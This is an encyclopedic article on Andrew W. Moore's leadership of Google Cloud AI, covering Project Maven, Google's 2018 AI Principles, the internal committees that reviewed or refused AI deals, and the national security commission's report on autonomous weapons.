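# Andrew W. Moore at Google Cloud AI and the company's responsible AI commitments

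## Project Maven, Google's AI Principles and Moore's appointment, 2017–2018

Andrew W. Moore is a British-born American computer scientist who headed Google Cloud AI from January 2019 to January 2023. Google Cloud is the division of Google that sells computing, storage and AI services to companies and governments. In 2018, before Moore took the job, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google responded by letting its contract run out and publishing its AI Principles, which set seven aims for its AI work and listed some applications it would not pursue. Moore was responsible for building and selling AI under those rules. In 2023 he went on to advise US Central Command, the military command responsible for the Middle East.

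### What Project Maven did

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017, when American drones were recording more video than the military's analysts could watch. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), he gave a small team the job of turning such data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed", beginning with footage from the campaign against Islamic State. Work wanted results in 90-day sprints. The team would organise data labelling, obtain algorithms for the key tasks, and fit them into existing military systems. The first algorithms were to detect objects in the video, classify them and alert an analyst.

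Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, described the plan at a technology conference a few months later. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, the immediate focus was 38 classes of object, and Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before. He said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", but that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Most of the later argument about Maven concerned the tension between those two remarks. The software found things in video, and a person decided how to respond, which could include a strike.

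### What Google supplied, and for how much

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 on an 18-month contract. Its agreement was with a contractor, ECS Federal, rather than directly with the Pentagon, and the terms barred either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, warned colleagues that the news "will eventually get out" and suggested releasing it on Google's own terms. Google did not, and the public learned of the contract in March 2018, when Conger and Cameron published *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* on Gizmodo.

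A Google spokesperson said the company was running a pilot project that provided programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine learning software, to help with object recognition on unclassified data. The spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human ..." and was "for non-offensive uses only".

That account omitted a good deal. EFF, the digital rights group, observed that the employees' protest letter implied that Google was contributing engineers and expertise as well as software. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) includes an internal timeline that confirms this. In October 2017 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, met 50 members of the project team at a Google laboratory. A week later people from Google Cloud visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use the product and,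 from June 2018, test it. Google's engineers were improving the user interface as well as the recognition software, and were considering harder uses than the initial detection, classification and "(limited) tracking". Anyone can download TensorFlow, but the timeline describes custom AI for a single customer, a kind of work that Google Cloud would later review separately from its standard products.

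Conger and Cameron reported that the military had been using Maven against Islamic State since December 2017, six months before Google's testers were due to start. The first tools used in the field may therefore have come from someone other than Google.

Figures for the contract's value conflict. Diane Greene, Google Cloud's chief executive, told a staff meeting that it was "only" for $9 million. Black wrote in a September 2017 email that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. Black also wrote that as the programme grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, but it could equally be the Pentagon's budget for all of Maven's suppliers. Google declined to discuss the emails, so nobody outside the company has reconciled the $9 million with the $15 million.

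Either sum was small for Google, and the sales team was mostly interested in what might follow. Black linked the deal to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to commercial cloud services, apparently referring to a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. She also said the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's security certification, which she called "priceless".

### The protest and the decision not to renew

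In their letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, employees wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the contract and rule out "warfare technology". *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures by 4 April 2018, including those of dozens of senior engineers. The number later passed 4,000, roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff by BNN Bloomberg's (2018) estimate.

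About a dozen people resigned. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Dublin, told the Internet Health Report (2022) that she also left over Maven. She had been at Google for nine years and led a team looking after part of its cloud infrastructure. More than 1,000 academics signed their own petition.

Greene gave way on 1 June, telling staff that Google would let the deal lapse in March 2019, according to people familiar with the meeting who spoke to Bloomberg (*Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). This was less than the letter had asked for. Six days later, Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* that "Google Cloud honors its contracts" and that the company would meet its existing obligations but do no follow-on work.

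Robert Work, who had left government by then, thought even this went too far. The Washington Times (2018) reported his reply to employees who feared that their work might help to take lives: "But what if it saves American lives?" Work and the protesters were both describing indirect consequences of the software, and both were plausible, since the military can use drone footage to warn troops of an ambush or to locate someone to kill.

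### The AI Principles of June 2018

Google published the AI Principles on 7 June 2018, the same day as Greene's post. The first part lists seven aims. The first six are that AI should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, respect privacy, and meet high scientific standards. The seventh is to make AI available only for uses that fit the other six. It lists factors for judging a proposed use, including how close the technology is to a harmful use, how unique it is, and whether Google would be supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one.

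The second part lists four kinds of application for which Google would not design or deploy AI:

- AI that does "overall harm" or is likely to. If the risk of harm was material, Google would go ahead only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and with safety constraints.
- Weapons, and any other technology with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping someone else to injure them.
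- Surveillance tools that collect or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms".
- Technologies with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Each entry has a qualifier that largely determines what it excludes. The first requires weighing harms against benefits, so it excludes nothing outright. The second plainly excludes a missile guidance system. It is much less clear whether it excludes software that labels vehicles in drone video, because the main purpose of such software is to save analysts' time, and any injury comes only after other people have made decisions. Shanahan always maintained that Maven was "not a weapons project". An opponent could answer that finding a target directly helps to hit it. The text does not mention Maven and supports both readings.

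Greene did not settle the question either. Her post said the Maven work was "low-res object identification" with the overall intent of saving lives, and that Google would complete it in a way consistent with the principles. She is therefore unlikely to have thought that the principles flatly prohibited it. Google gave up Maven without ever saying that the project violated its principles, which left room for similar work later.

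Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who had helped write an open letter against the contract, criticized the surveillance clause. In Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*, he said that international norms on espionage, mass surveillance and drone surveillance are "all contested and debated". This is a strong point, because a company that promises to keep within accepted norms has promised little where governments do not agree on any. Castelino (2018) reported in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban on fully autonomous weapons, welcomed the pledge, but Castelino doubted whether the principles could stop another project like Maven. The 2018 text did not say who would apply the principles to a particular deal. Google Cloud later gave that task to review committees, and Google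 rewrote the principles in February 2025.

The document still allowed a wide range of work for armed forces. Google said it would continue to work with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Greene added productivity tools and "other forms of cloud initiatives". The four exclusions apply only to AI, so they do not cover ordinary storage, email or computing power, whatever the customer uses them for. Greene acknowledged this limit when she wrote that Google could not control "all downstream uses" of its technology.

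### Moore's background and appointment

On 10 September 2018, Greene (2018) announced in *Google Cloud AI* that Moore would take over the AI group at the end of the year and advise it in the meantime. Moore had earned his doctorate at Cambridge in 1991 and joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1993. In his machine learning research, he worked on helping robots sense and respond to their surroundings and on applying statistical methods to very large datasets. Google recruited him in 2006 to open its Pittsburgh office where, according to the World Economic Forum's *Andrew Moore*, he led projects on advertising, shopping and fraud detection. He returned to Carnegie Mellon in August 2014 as dean of computer science and held the post until he rejoined Google.

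As dean, Moore spoke often about AI and defence. He told a Senate subcommittee in November 2016 that the country needed far more AI experts. He argued that they would serve government as well as industry, with uses ranging from veterans' hospitals to better protection for soldiers (Spice, 2016, *U.S. Needs To Train More AI Experts To Stave Off Global Competitors*). He also contributed to a Navy advisory report on unmanned systems in 2017.

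Moore's closest tie to Maven was through its founder, Robert Work. The two co-chaired a task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2018) announced the appointment on 15 March 2018, though The Next Web's *Google Cloud’s new AI head comes with his own ties* (2018) mistakenly dated it to May. Moore therefore took on the role in the same month that Google's part in Maven became public, and six months before Google named him head of Google Cloud AI. In the announcement he said that AI systems should empower people and that the central concern was a design that "keeps ultimate decision authority with the human".

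Business Insider found a 2017 talk in which Moore said it was already possible to be "surveilling pretty much the whole word with autonomous drones" (he presumably said "world"). He added, "I'm not saying we'd want to do that", but he saw no technical obstacle and said, "This is now practical." In the same talk he suggested that digital assistants could help commanders by reducing the confusion of battle, and warned that hostile groups could also build AI quickly. None of this amounts to a call for mass surveillance, and it doesn't conflict with what he told the think tank, since a human can keep the final decision in a system that watches everybody. Human control addressed fears about autonomous weapons, but many of the Maven protesters objected to Google working for the military at all.

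One former employee who had opposed Maven told Business Insider that the hire was "like a punch in the face to the over 4,000 Googlers who signed". Google's spokesman declined to comment.

Leaked emails had drawn Moore's predecessor, Fei-Fei Li, into the controversy over Maven. In them she called the mention of AI in the contract "red meat to the media" and urged colleagues to protect the group's "very positive images". Bloomberg's *Fei-Fei Li, Google’s AI maven, returns to academia* (2018) reported that she was leaving "after controversy" over the Pentagon deal. Greene announced that Li was returning to Stanford University "as originally planned". The known facts fit Google's version reasonably well. Li had come on leave from Stanford almost two years earlier and, according to GeekWire, had kept her position as head of its AI laboratory. Beyond the timing, there is no evidence that Maven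 caused her departure.

Moore's own view of Google's decision is harder to establish. A BBC interviewer later said that he had voiced concern about it, but the original remark has not been found. No such concern appears in Business Insider's survey of his statements on defence, or in the reports on his appointment in The Next Web and GeekWire.

When Moore started in January 2019, the Maven contract had about two months left, and the division he joined was still delivering the work. Google continued until the contract ended, according to Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon*, and Shanahan said afterwards that the Pentagon had received "products that we were very pleased with". No published account connects Moore with that work.

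Google remained partly involved in Maven after its contract ended. In an email to staff obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that another technology company would take over and run some of the workloads on Google's servers, using "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI". Google had approved the new vendor in an internal ethics review. Walker did not name the vendor or say which parts of Maven the servers would support.

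## How Google Cloud reviewed AI products and custom deals, 2019–2022

When Moore took over in January 2019, the AI Principles were seven months old, and Google Cloud had to use them to decide what to build and for whom. One internal committee, Iced Tea, reviewed AI products meant for many customers, and another, Lemonaid, reviewed proposed deals to build custom AI for one customer. The Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a company-wide panel of senior executives and engineers, sat above both and ruled on questions affecting several products. *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires 'Iced Tea' and 'Lemonaid'* (Kahn, 2022) reports that Moore thought both committee names were acronyms, but that the full names had been forgotten.

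### Why Google Cloud had its own committees

Google already had a central team, Responsible Innovation, and any employee could ask for a review of a product, research paper or partnership. Tracy Frey (later Pizzo Frey), who ran Google Cloud's reviews, said in Synced's *A Look at Google's Efforts to Earn Public Trust Through ML Fairness* (2020) that the division's position was different because it often sells components that other companies combine into their own products. Her reviewers had to consider uses that Google would not design itself. She said the division had begun similar reviews before Google published the principles.

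Moore's team built one such component, a system that finds defects in manufactured goods. They trained it on millions of images of industrial products, and it worked reasonably well even on a type of product that was not in the training data. Moore told Kahn that a company using a ready-made model like this may know little or nothing about its training data, and so may not notice hidden biases. He also said that most of Google's customers paid less attention to such risks than they should. If he was right, the supplier's review might be the only careful review a system received.

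### How a review worked

Iced Tea reviewed new products that the division set out to develop with advanced technology. It also reviewed similar products already on sale when the reviews began, as Frey (2020) explained in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI*. Reviewers looked at the social setting in which people would use a product and assessed its possible benefits and harms under each principle. The committee then discussed the case in a live meeting and drew up an "alignment plan" of actions to take. Members came from across Google and ranged from junior staff to senior executives, and several had backgrounds in philosophy, ethics or social science.

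The Lemonaid committee reviewed prospective deals in which Google would build custom AI for a client. Well before anyone signed, it asked whether the project might use the technology in ways that violated the principles.

Accounts of Lemonaid's membership differ. A Reuters report carried by Claims Journal in September 2021 put it at about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* describes a committee of four senior executives from different parts of the business, who all had to agree. The committee may have shrunk, or the four may have held the deciding votes while a larger group joined the discussion.

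By September 2020 Lemonaid was not examining every sale. Frey wrote that Google Cloud had already reviewed its generally available products (the standard services that any customer can buy) and made an alignment plan for each. Deal reviews could therefore concentrate on custom work and unusual uses of the standard products. Reviewers did not have to debate the same product, such as a translation service, again for every buyer, but this approach relied heavily on the original product review. If Iced Tea approved a tool and a customer then used it for something harmful that looked ordinary, Lemonaid might never see the deal.

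Both committees relied on earlier decisions, which Frey called "case law". Google's central team kept a library of case studies, and Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) explains that repeated cases about one technology could lead to a company-wide policy. Several reviews of synthetic speech, for instance, ended in a decision not to release the models as open source, because they could be misused. Reviews still required judgment. Frey had tried to write a decision tree to sort acceptable proposals from unacceptable ones, but concluded that this was impossible. The answer depended on the combination of technology, data, use and setting, and no two cases matched on all of them.

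After a review, the committee could narrow a product to one use, add terms of service, require guidance for customers, or refuse approval. Cloud AI Hub, a repository where outside organisations could share machine learning models, went ahead with conditions. Because Google could not easily check everything that others uploaded, it wrote special terms for the service, promised to remove problematic content and planned tools to help users identify trustworthy models, according to its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019).

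Reviewers could also change a product that customers were already using. In 2019 an employee ran a photograph of themselves through Cloud Vision, Google's image-labelling service, and it got their gender wrong. Synced reported that a review then found a breach of the principle on unfair bias. Google Cloud removed gender labels from the service in 2020.

Cases went up to the ATRC when they were especially complex, set a precedent or affected several parts of Google. The council could change a project substantially or stop it. In 2021 it considered large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It decided that research could continue "cautiously" but that Google should not launch any such model without a full review.

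### Credit scoring

The best publicly documented refusal concerns lending. Google had worried since 2017 that AI would judge borrowers unfairly. In 2019 the Iced Tea committee decided that Google Cloud should not offer a product for assessing creditworthiness because, with the data and technology of the time, it could disadvantage people by gender or race. The committee reconsidered in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion.

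In September 2020 a financial services company asked Google Cloud for a custom system to help it decide whom to lend to. The company thought AI could assess borrowers better than other methods. Google Cloud had commercial reasons to accept, since it already had several large banks as customers and expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year.

Lemonaid discussed the proposal for weeks and voted unanimously against it in October. According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, the committee reasoned that the system would have to learn from past data and patterns. If lenders had treated people of colour or other marginalised groups unfairly, the model would probably reproduce their decisions. A more accurate model would not necessarily help, since it might only reproduce those decisions more closely.

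Lemonaid had rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. Pizzo Frey and her counterpart in sales were eager for a broader ruling, presumably to avoid working on deals that were bound to fail. The committee then adopted a policy of declining all financial services deals related to creditworthiness until it could resolve its concerns.

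Google describes the policy slightly differently, as a pause on custom AI for creditworthiness, still in force in late 2021. It says that Lemonaid had decided not to pursue "many" of the proposals it evaluated in 2020, which suggests that a few may have gone ahead before the policy took effect. Even so, the case is good evidence that the reviews could override a commercial interest. Google also had a selfish reason to be careful, because a lending system that discriminated would have damaged its reputation as well as its client's.

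### Emotion and stress

In 2020 the ATRC, the more senior review body, held back new services for reading people's emotions, partly because cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. Iced Tea then blocked 13 emotions that Google Cloud had planned to add to an existing tool, including embarrassment and contentment.

The existing tool was harder to deal with than the planned feature, because withdrawing it could break software that customers had already built. Since 2015 Google had sold a service that labeled photographs of faces as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. The cultural objection to the 13 new labels applies equally to those four, but the service remained on sale while Iced Tea reviewed it in 2021. Pizzo Frey and Jen Gennai, who led Responsible Innovation, told Reuters that Google might soon replace it with a system that described movements such as a frown or a smile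 without interpreting them.

Lemonaid also considered a similar proposal involving audio. A customer wanted to monitor callers to its support centres and estimate how stressed they were from their breathing rate and tone of voice. Moore told Kahn that Google stayed away from the project because the danger of racial or ethnic bias was too great.

### Facial recognition

Customers in several industries had asked Google Cloud for facial recognition. In 2018, before Moore arrived, the division's product reviewers proposed not to offer it as a general service until Google had worked through the technical and policy questions. The ATRC agreed and advised the team to look for narrow uses instead.

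Moore defended this decision at a Google event in London in November 2019, according to The Register's *Explain yourself, mister*. He said Google had strong facial recognition technology but would only put it in products where it could be sure of "the right purpose". A general service would have let any customer's software submit a face and get a match, and Google would have had little idea whether the customer was sorting holiday photographs or following someone through a city.

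The first narrow product was Celebrity Recognition, which media companies could use to search their film and video libraries for famous people. Google commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a non-profit that advises businesses. BSR warned that customers might use the tool for surveillance, and the product team adopted its recommendations, as Google described in 2020. Only vetted customers could use the service, and only on professionally produced material. Google defined "celebrity" narrowly and let the people on the list opt out. Customers could not add names, even for private use, which prevented the most obvious way of tracking an ordinary person.

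These restrictions were much more specific than the clause on surveillance in the AI Principles. They depended on Google knowing who its customers were and what footage they had, which is far easier with a few media companies than with a service open to everyone.

### Detecting workers' safety equipment

At the same London event, Moore talked about a system to check that people on construction sites were wearing helmets. He said it seemed "obviously good" at first, but some would argue that it helped create a world in which employers monitor workers "in an inhuman way". He said Google had to "work through the complexities", but did not say which view should prevail.

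By January 2022, Moore had also raised concerns about software to detect factory workers' safety equipment, which Google Cloud had considered. He asked whether managers could use it to invade workers' privacy or obstruct a union, and whether a repressive government could adapt it to watch public spaces and track dissidents. Kahn reported that Google had been wary of developing such software for these reasons.

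Google went on to sell a ready-made detector for personal protective equipment as part of Vertex AI Vision, a service for analysing video from customers' cameras. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Vision release notes*, which use the service's later name, date its preview to 11 October 2022 and its general availability to 7 December 2022. The notes do not give a separate date for the detector, but the sample output in Google Cloud's *Personal protective equipment (PPE) detector guide* has a timestamp of 10 November 2022. The detector was therefore probably working by that date, when Moore was still in charge of Google Cloud AI.

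The detector finds people in a video stream and checks each person for helmets, masks and gloves. It then scores how well the equipment covers the relevant part of the body, from 0 to 1. The guide warns customers about poor lighting, unusual camera angles and objects that are too small in the frame, but none of its listed limitations concerns unions, privacy or dissidents.

Google may have dealt with those concerns elsewhere. Google says on the *Vertex AI Vision* product page that it developed the service in line with its responsible AI principles, and the service offers a model that blurs people in video. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* describes new guidelines the company was testing for reviewing surveillance technology, including in workplaces. One suggested safeguard was a contract requiring face blurring. It is not publicly known whether Iced Tea applied these guidelines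 to the detector or what persuaded Google to sell it. Once the detector was a standard product, an employer who bought it for a factory would probably not have needed a deal review either.

### Explainable AI and the "black box"

To judge a model's fairness, reviewers need some idea of how it reaches its results. With many machine learning models, known as "black boxes", people can see the inputs and outputs but learn little from inspecting the millions of numbers in between. On 21 November 2019 Google Cloud launched a set of tools to help people understand such models. Frey (2019) introduced the tools in *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI*.

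The main tool calculated feature attributions, which measure how much each piece of input data contributed to a prediction. They always start from a baseline prediction, such as the one for an average case. According to Google Cloud, the baseline plus all the attributions equals the prediction.

Suppose a restaurant uses a model to predict delivery times. The baseline is 30 minutes, and for one order the model predicts 42. The tool might attribute 9 extra minutes to the distance and 5 to rain, and subtract 2 because the roads are quiet at that hour. These attributions add up to 12 minutes, the difference between the baseline and the prediction. With a baseline of 36 minutes, they would have to add up to 6, so the choice of baseline affects the explanation.

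The figures describe the model and may not describe the world accurately. In the example, rain added five minutes to the prediction, but rain itself may not slow the drivers down. Perhaps more people order food when it rains, and the kitchen falls behind. Frey acknowledged this limit at the launch, writing that the tool reflects patterns the model found in the data and does not reveal "fundamental relationships".

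Moore told The Register that such tools had already saved Google from a serious mistake. Researchers were working on software to classify chest X-rays, and it performed much better than they had thought possible. They used the explanation tools to find out why it was diagnosing lung cancer in particular images. In many of the positive training examples, a doctor had lightly marked where the tumour seemed to be, and the software had learned to detect the mark. X-rays that no doctor had yet examined would not have had this mark, so Google pulled back the launch.

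The story shows that the tools can be useful, but the researchers first had to be suspicious of a result that looked good, and then recognise that the highlighted area was a pen mark and not a tumour.

Moore made a much bigger claim to the BBC in the same month, quoted by BigDATAwire (2019): "The era of black box machine learning is behind us." He described a method based on counterfactuals, in which the software works out how a prediction would have changed without one piece of information, such as the colour of a shopper's shirt in a system estimating how quickly the shopper was walking. Many such tests gradually show which information affects the model's predictions. BigDATAwire pointed out that Google's version worked only with models built in TensorFlow and running on Google Cloud.

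Moore was much more cautious when he spoke to The Register. He said explainability was "not a panacea" and called the product a "diagnostic tool to help a knowledgeable data scientist". Problems could still arise in "all kinds of ways", he said, and he wanted every user to read Google's paper on the dangers, such as mistaking correlation for causation. His description here is the more accurate one, because feature attributions show which inputs mattered to one prediction but don't explain most of the calculation that produced it.

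Researchers can now trace some of that calculation, but much of it is still opaque. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal steps of one of the company's models and reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Criticism of internal review

In late March 2019, less than three months after Moore started, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider difficult questions about AI. Almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others in the industry signed a letter against its membership, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). One conservative member attracted particular opposition. Google ended the council on 4 April, adding a note to its announcement, *An external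 advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), to say that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that the company would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

The collapse strengthened the suspicion that company ethics panels were "mere window dressing", as sceptics put it in KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. A critic named Wagner told The Verge that most ethics principles were not binding and lacked any institutional framework, so companies could agree that an issue was important and carry on as before. This criticism fits Google Cloud less well, because its committees had procedures and the power to refuse work, and the credit policy shows that they used that power.

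The committees belonged to the company they were supposed to restrain, which is a harder objection for Google to answer. Rights activists told Reuters that such panels cannot be truly independent, and that competition limits how much they disclose. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, said that company committees could be better than any other solution if they were transparent and independent, but he thought this was unrealistic and favoured external oversight. In 2020 Frey was in charge of product strategy and operations for Cloud AI as well as its ethics reviews, so she had a professional interest in the products her committees might block.

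Frey responded to the complaint about secrecy by writing that publishing every decision would break Google's commitments to privacy, and that she did not think that level of transparency was necessary. She argued that no decision would please everyone, but that people who understood how Google reached its decisions might trust the process even when they disagreed with the result. Confidentiality is a fair reason not to name a client, but a weaker reason for silence about a standard product such as the safety-equipment detector, where there is no client to protect. Frey also pointed to outside help, such as BSR's human rights work. BSR could advise Google, but the company made the final decision.

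She also argued that careful review could help Google sell AI. In a survey she cited, more than 90 per cent of executives had encountered ethical problems when adopting AI, and 40 per cent of those had abandoned the project. This commercial incentive works best for harms that customers notice and care about. For example, the people who object to workplace cameras may not be the ones buying them.

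Moore was more concerned that companies would try to automate the job. He told Kahn that he got "really angry" when people claimed to have an automatic system for catching ethical problems. "We're nowhere near that," he said. He thought the best safeguard for the time being was careful human review, with hard questions about intended uses, abuse and unintended consequences, combined with thorough testing for bias. The X-ray episode supports him, since people had to find the problem. But Galaski could accept all of this and still want some of the reviewers to come from outside Google.

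Outsiders also cannot judge how strict the committees were overall. Google has reported that it reviewed hundreds of AI projects a year across the company, without saying how many came from Google Cloud or how many it refused. Most of what the public knows about the refusals comes from Google's own reports and from interviews with Pizzo Frey, Gennai and Moore, who chose which cases to discuss.

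## Military and government customers under the AI Principles, 2019–2022

In early November 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, appeared on stage in Washington with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had left Project Maven to run the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018 to advise on AI and defence, hosted the event. Moore was a member of the commission.

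Google had been under political attack since giving up Maven, and critics also disliked its 2017 decision to open an AI laboratory in Beijing. Brustein and Bergen (2019) recount in *Google's Defense Dilemma* that General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the company was "indirectly benefiting the Chinese military". The investor Peter Thiel called it "seemingly treasonous". President Trump promised an investigation, although his administration later said it had no concerns about Google's work in China.

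Walker said leaving Maven had been a decision about "a discrete contract, not a broader statement" about working with the Pentagon. According to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department*, he listed current projects with Shanahan's centre on cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation. Google was also working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on more reliable AI and better computer hardware, and was seeking certifications to handle classified data.

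Walker explained the withdrawal as a "reset" while Google wrote its AI Principles and set up reviews. This explanation is incomplete at best, because both were in place before the contract ended, and Google could have renewed it if it had only been waiting for rules. Walker did not cite the staff protest as a reason, and he did not say that Google would work on Maven again.

Walker ruled out weapons work, partly because "we recognize the limits of our experience in that area," Breaking Defense reported. That reason might no longer hold if Google gained experience, but the weapons clause in the AI Principles would still apply. Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon* reported that Walker also attributed the choice of non-weapons work to the principles.

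### Moore's answers in November 2019

Later that month the BBC interviewed Moore in London. LMD's *Google tackles the black box problem with Explainable AI* reprints the interview, which the BBC had edited for length. The interviewer asked whether Google had been wrong to drop Maven. Moore replied, "That was before my time," and declined to comment on the decision. He said that technology companies "do have an obligation to help protect countries and societies". He gave the example of Google's work with a US government agency on detecting deepfakes, which are realistic but artificial videos and images.

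The interviewer also asked whether companies should sometimes push back against employee activism. Moore said that Google had "massive internal arguments" about nearly everything, including the shape of buttons, and that leaders eventually had to decide. His answer did not really address the Maven protest, in which employees had objected to an entire line of business.

Moore said that the AI Principles ruled out work on "offensive weapons systems". The weapons clause is broader, because it does not distinguish attack from defence and also covers technology mainly meant to help someone injure people. Moore's phrase leaves out an automatic gun that guards a base, which is defensive but still meant to injure people. It also leaves out targeting software, which may not be a weapons system but could directly help someone use one.

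He was probably speaking loosely. In the same week, Moore said Walker had made it clear that Google did not want to be involved in developing weapons, and he did not use the word "offensive" (Smolaks, 2019, *Google Cloud tackles adoption roadblocks with AI explainability toolkit*). Moore also said his staff referred back to the principles whenever they advised companies on projects.

### The National Security Commission on AI

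James Mattis, then defense secretary, had nominated Moore to the NSCAI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, the founder of Project Maven, was vice chair. The 15 members also included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. They approved their final report unanimously before submitting it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami (2021).

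NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the report's chapter on weapons, concluded that the United States could use autonomous weapons lawfully if it designed and tested them properly and a human authorised their use. The commissioners wanted human judgment in any decision to kill, but once a commander had authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, a weapon could complete the remaining steps alone. A weapon operating for a long time in a city might need new authorisation more often than one under the sea, where conditions change less and there are fewer people to hit by mistake.

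The commissioners trusted the Pentagon's existing rules, which require senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development starts and again before troops receive it. They doubted that Russia and China had equivalent rules.

They opposed a global ban on such weapons because governments had not agreed on a definition, and nobody could check compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons, which those countries would be unlikely to allow. They also argued that Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a treaty would mostly restrain the states that obey international law.

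The argument about checking compliance is weaker than it looks, because in the same chapter the commissioners urged the United States to seek pledges from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They admitted that nobody could verify those pledges either, but thought the pledges could still make the world more stable. Their case against a ban therefore depends more on the other two reasons. They were open to narrower agreements that countries could verify, and they warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons might escalate a conflict by accident. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* drew attention to that warning.

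None of this is necessarily Moore's own opinion. NSCAI's *Preface* says the commissioners "reached consensus", but a member can accept a 756-page report without agreeing with all of it. In 2018 Moore said that AI systems should leave "ultimate decision authority" with a human. Whether the commission's position meets that standard depends on whether approving a group of targets counts as the ultimate decision.

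At the final meeting, Moore called China's surveillance experiments Orwellian and said he was pleased that American companies had been cautious about facial recognition, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). "We have to develop technology which preserves our western values," he said. He added that it was also necessary to prepare for a world in which others did not. His division had declined to sell a general facial recognition service.

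The commission's advice on industry raised a more direct conflict of interest. WIRED reported in *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021) that the commissioners wanted the Pentagon to build an internal AI platform using computing and storage from "a pool of vetted cloud companies", and to buy commercial AI for its administrative work. Four of the companies that could expect to benefit had people on the commission. The commission counted 19 of its recommendations in the defence budget that Congress approved in December 2020.

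Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise the Maven protests at Google, called the commission "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body". Its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, answered that most members came from outside the technology industry and that the commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics. Both points are true of the commission as a whole, but neither settles whether the cloud companies' executives should have helped write the advice on buying cloud services.

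Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, evidently aware of the potential conflict of interest, told reporters that he had abstained from developing recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector. It is not publicly established whether Moore did the same. When WIRED asked Moore about conflicts of interest, he said he was honoured to serve and hoped the work would "strengthen American AI leadership". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, won a lawsuit that forced the commission to release members' ethics forms, but the commission blacked out the details.

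### Rust, cancer and pilot training

Moore's favourite example of Google's military work was inspecting Navy ships for corrosion. In his written *Statement of Dr. Andrew Moore* (2022) for a Senate hearing, he said that the Navy flew commercial drones around its ships and took millions of pictures of hulls and other hard-to-reach places. Google Cloud's software looked for corrosion in the pictures and alerted a Navy analyst, who reviewed each case and scheduled repairs. Moore said this had saved the Navy thousands of hours a year.

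He also said that the software had identified corrosion "with confidence scores of more than 90%" and very few false positives. A confidence score is the model's estimate of how likely a particular detection is to be correct, so scores above 90% do not mean that the software was right more than 90% of the time. To measure accuracy, inspectors would have to examine the same ships and compare their findings with the software's.

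Moore gave no figure for missed corrosion, which may be more expensive for the Navy than false alarms. Suppose a hull has 100 patches of rust and the software correctly flags 40 of them, each with a confidence score above 90 per cent. It has produced no false positives, but it has missed 60 patches. The analyst reviewing the alerts would catch a false alarm, but would have no alert for a missed patch.

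The project fits well within the AI Principles because it is for maintenance and a person decides what to repair. It would not satisfy the Maven protesters who objected to any military work, since repairing a warship makes it more ready to fight.

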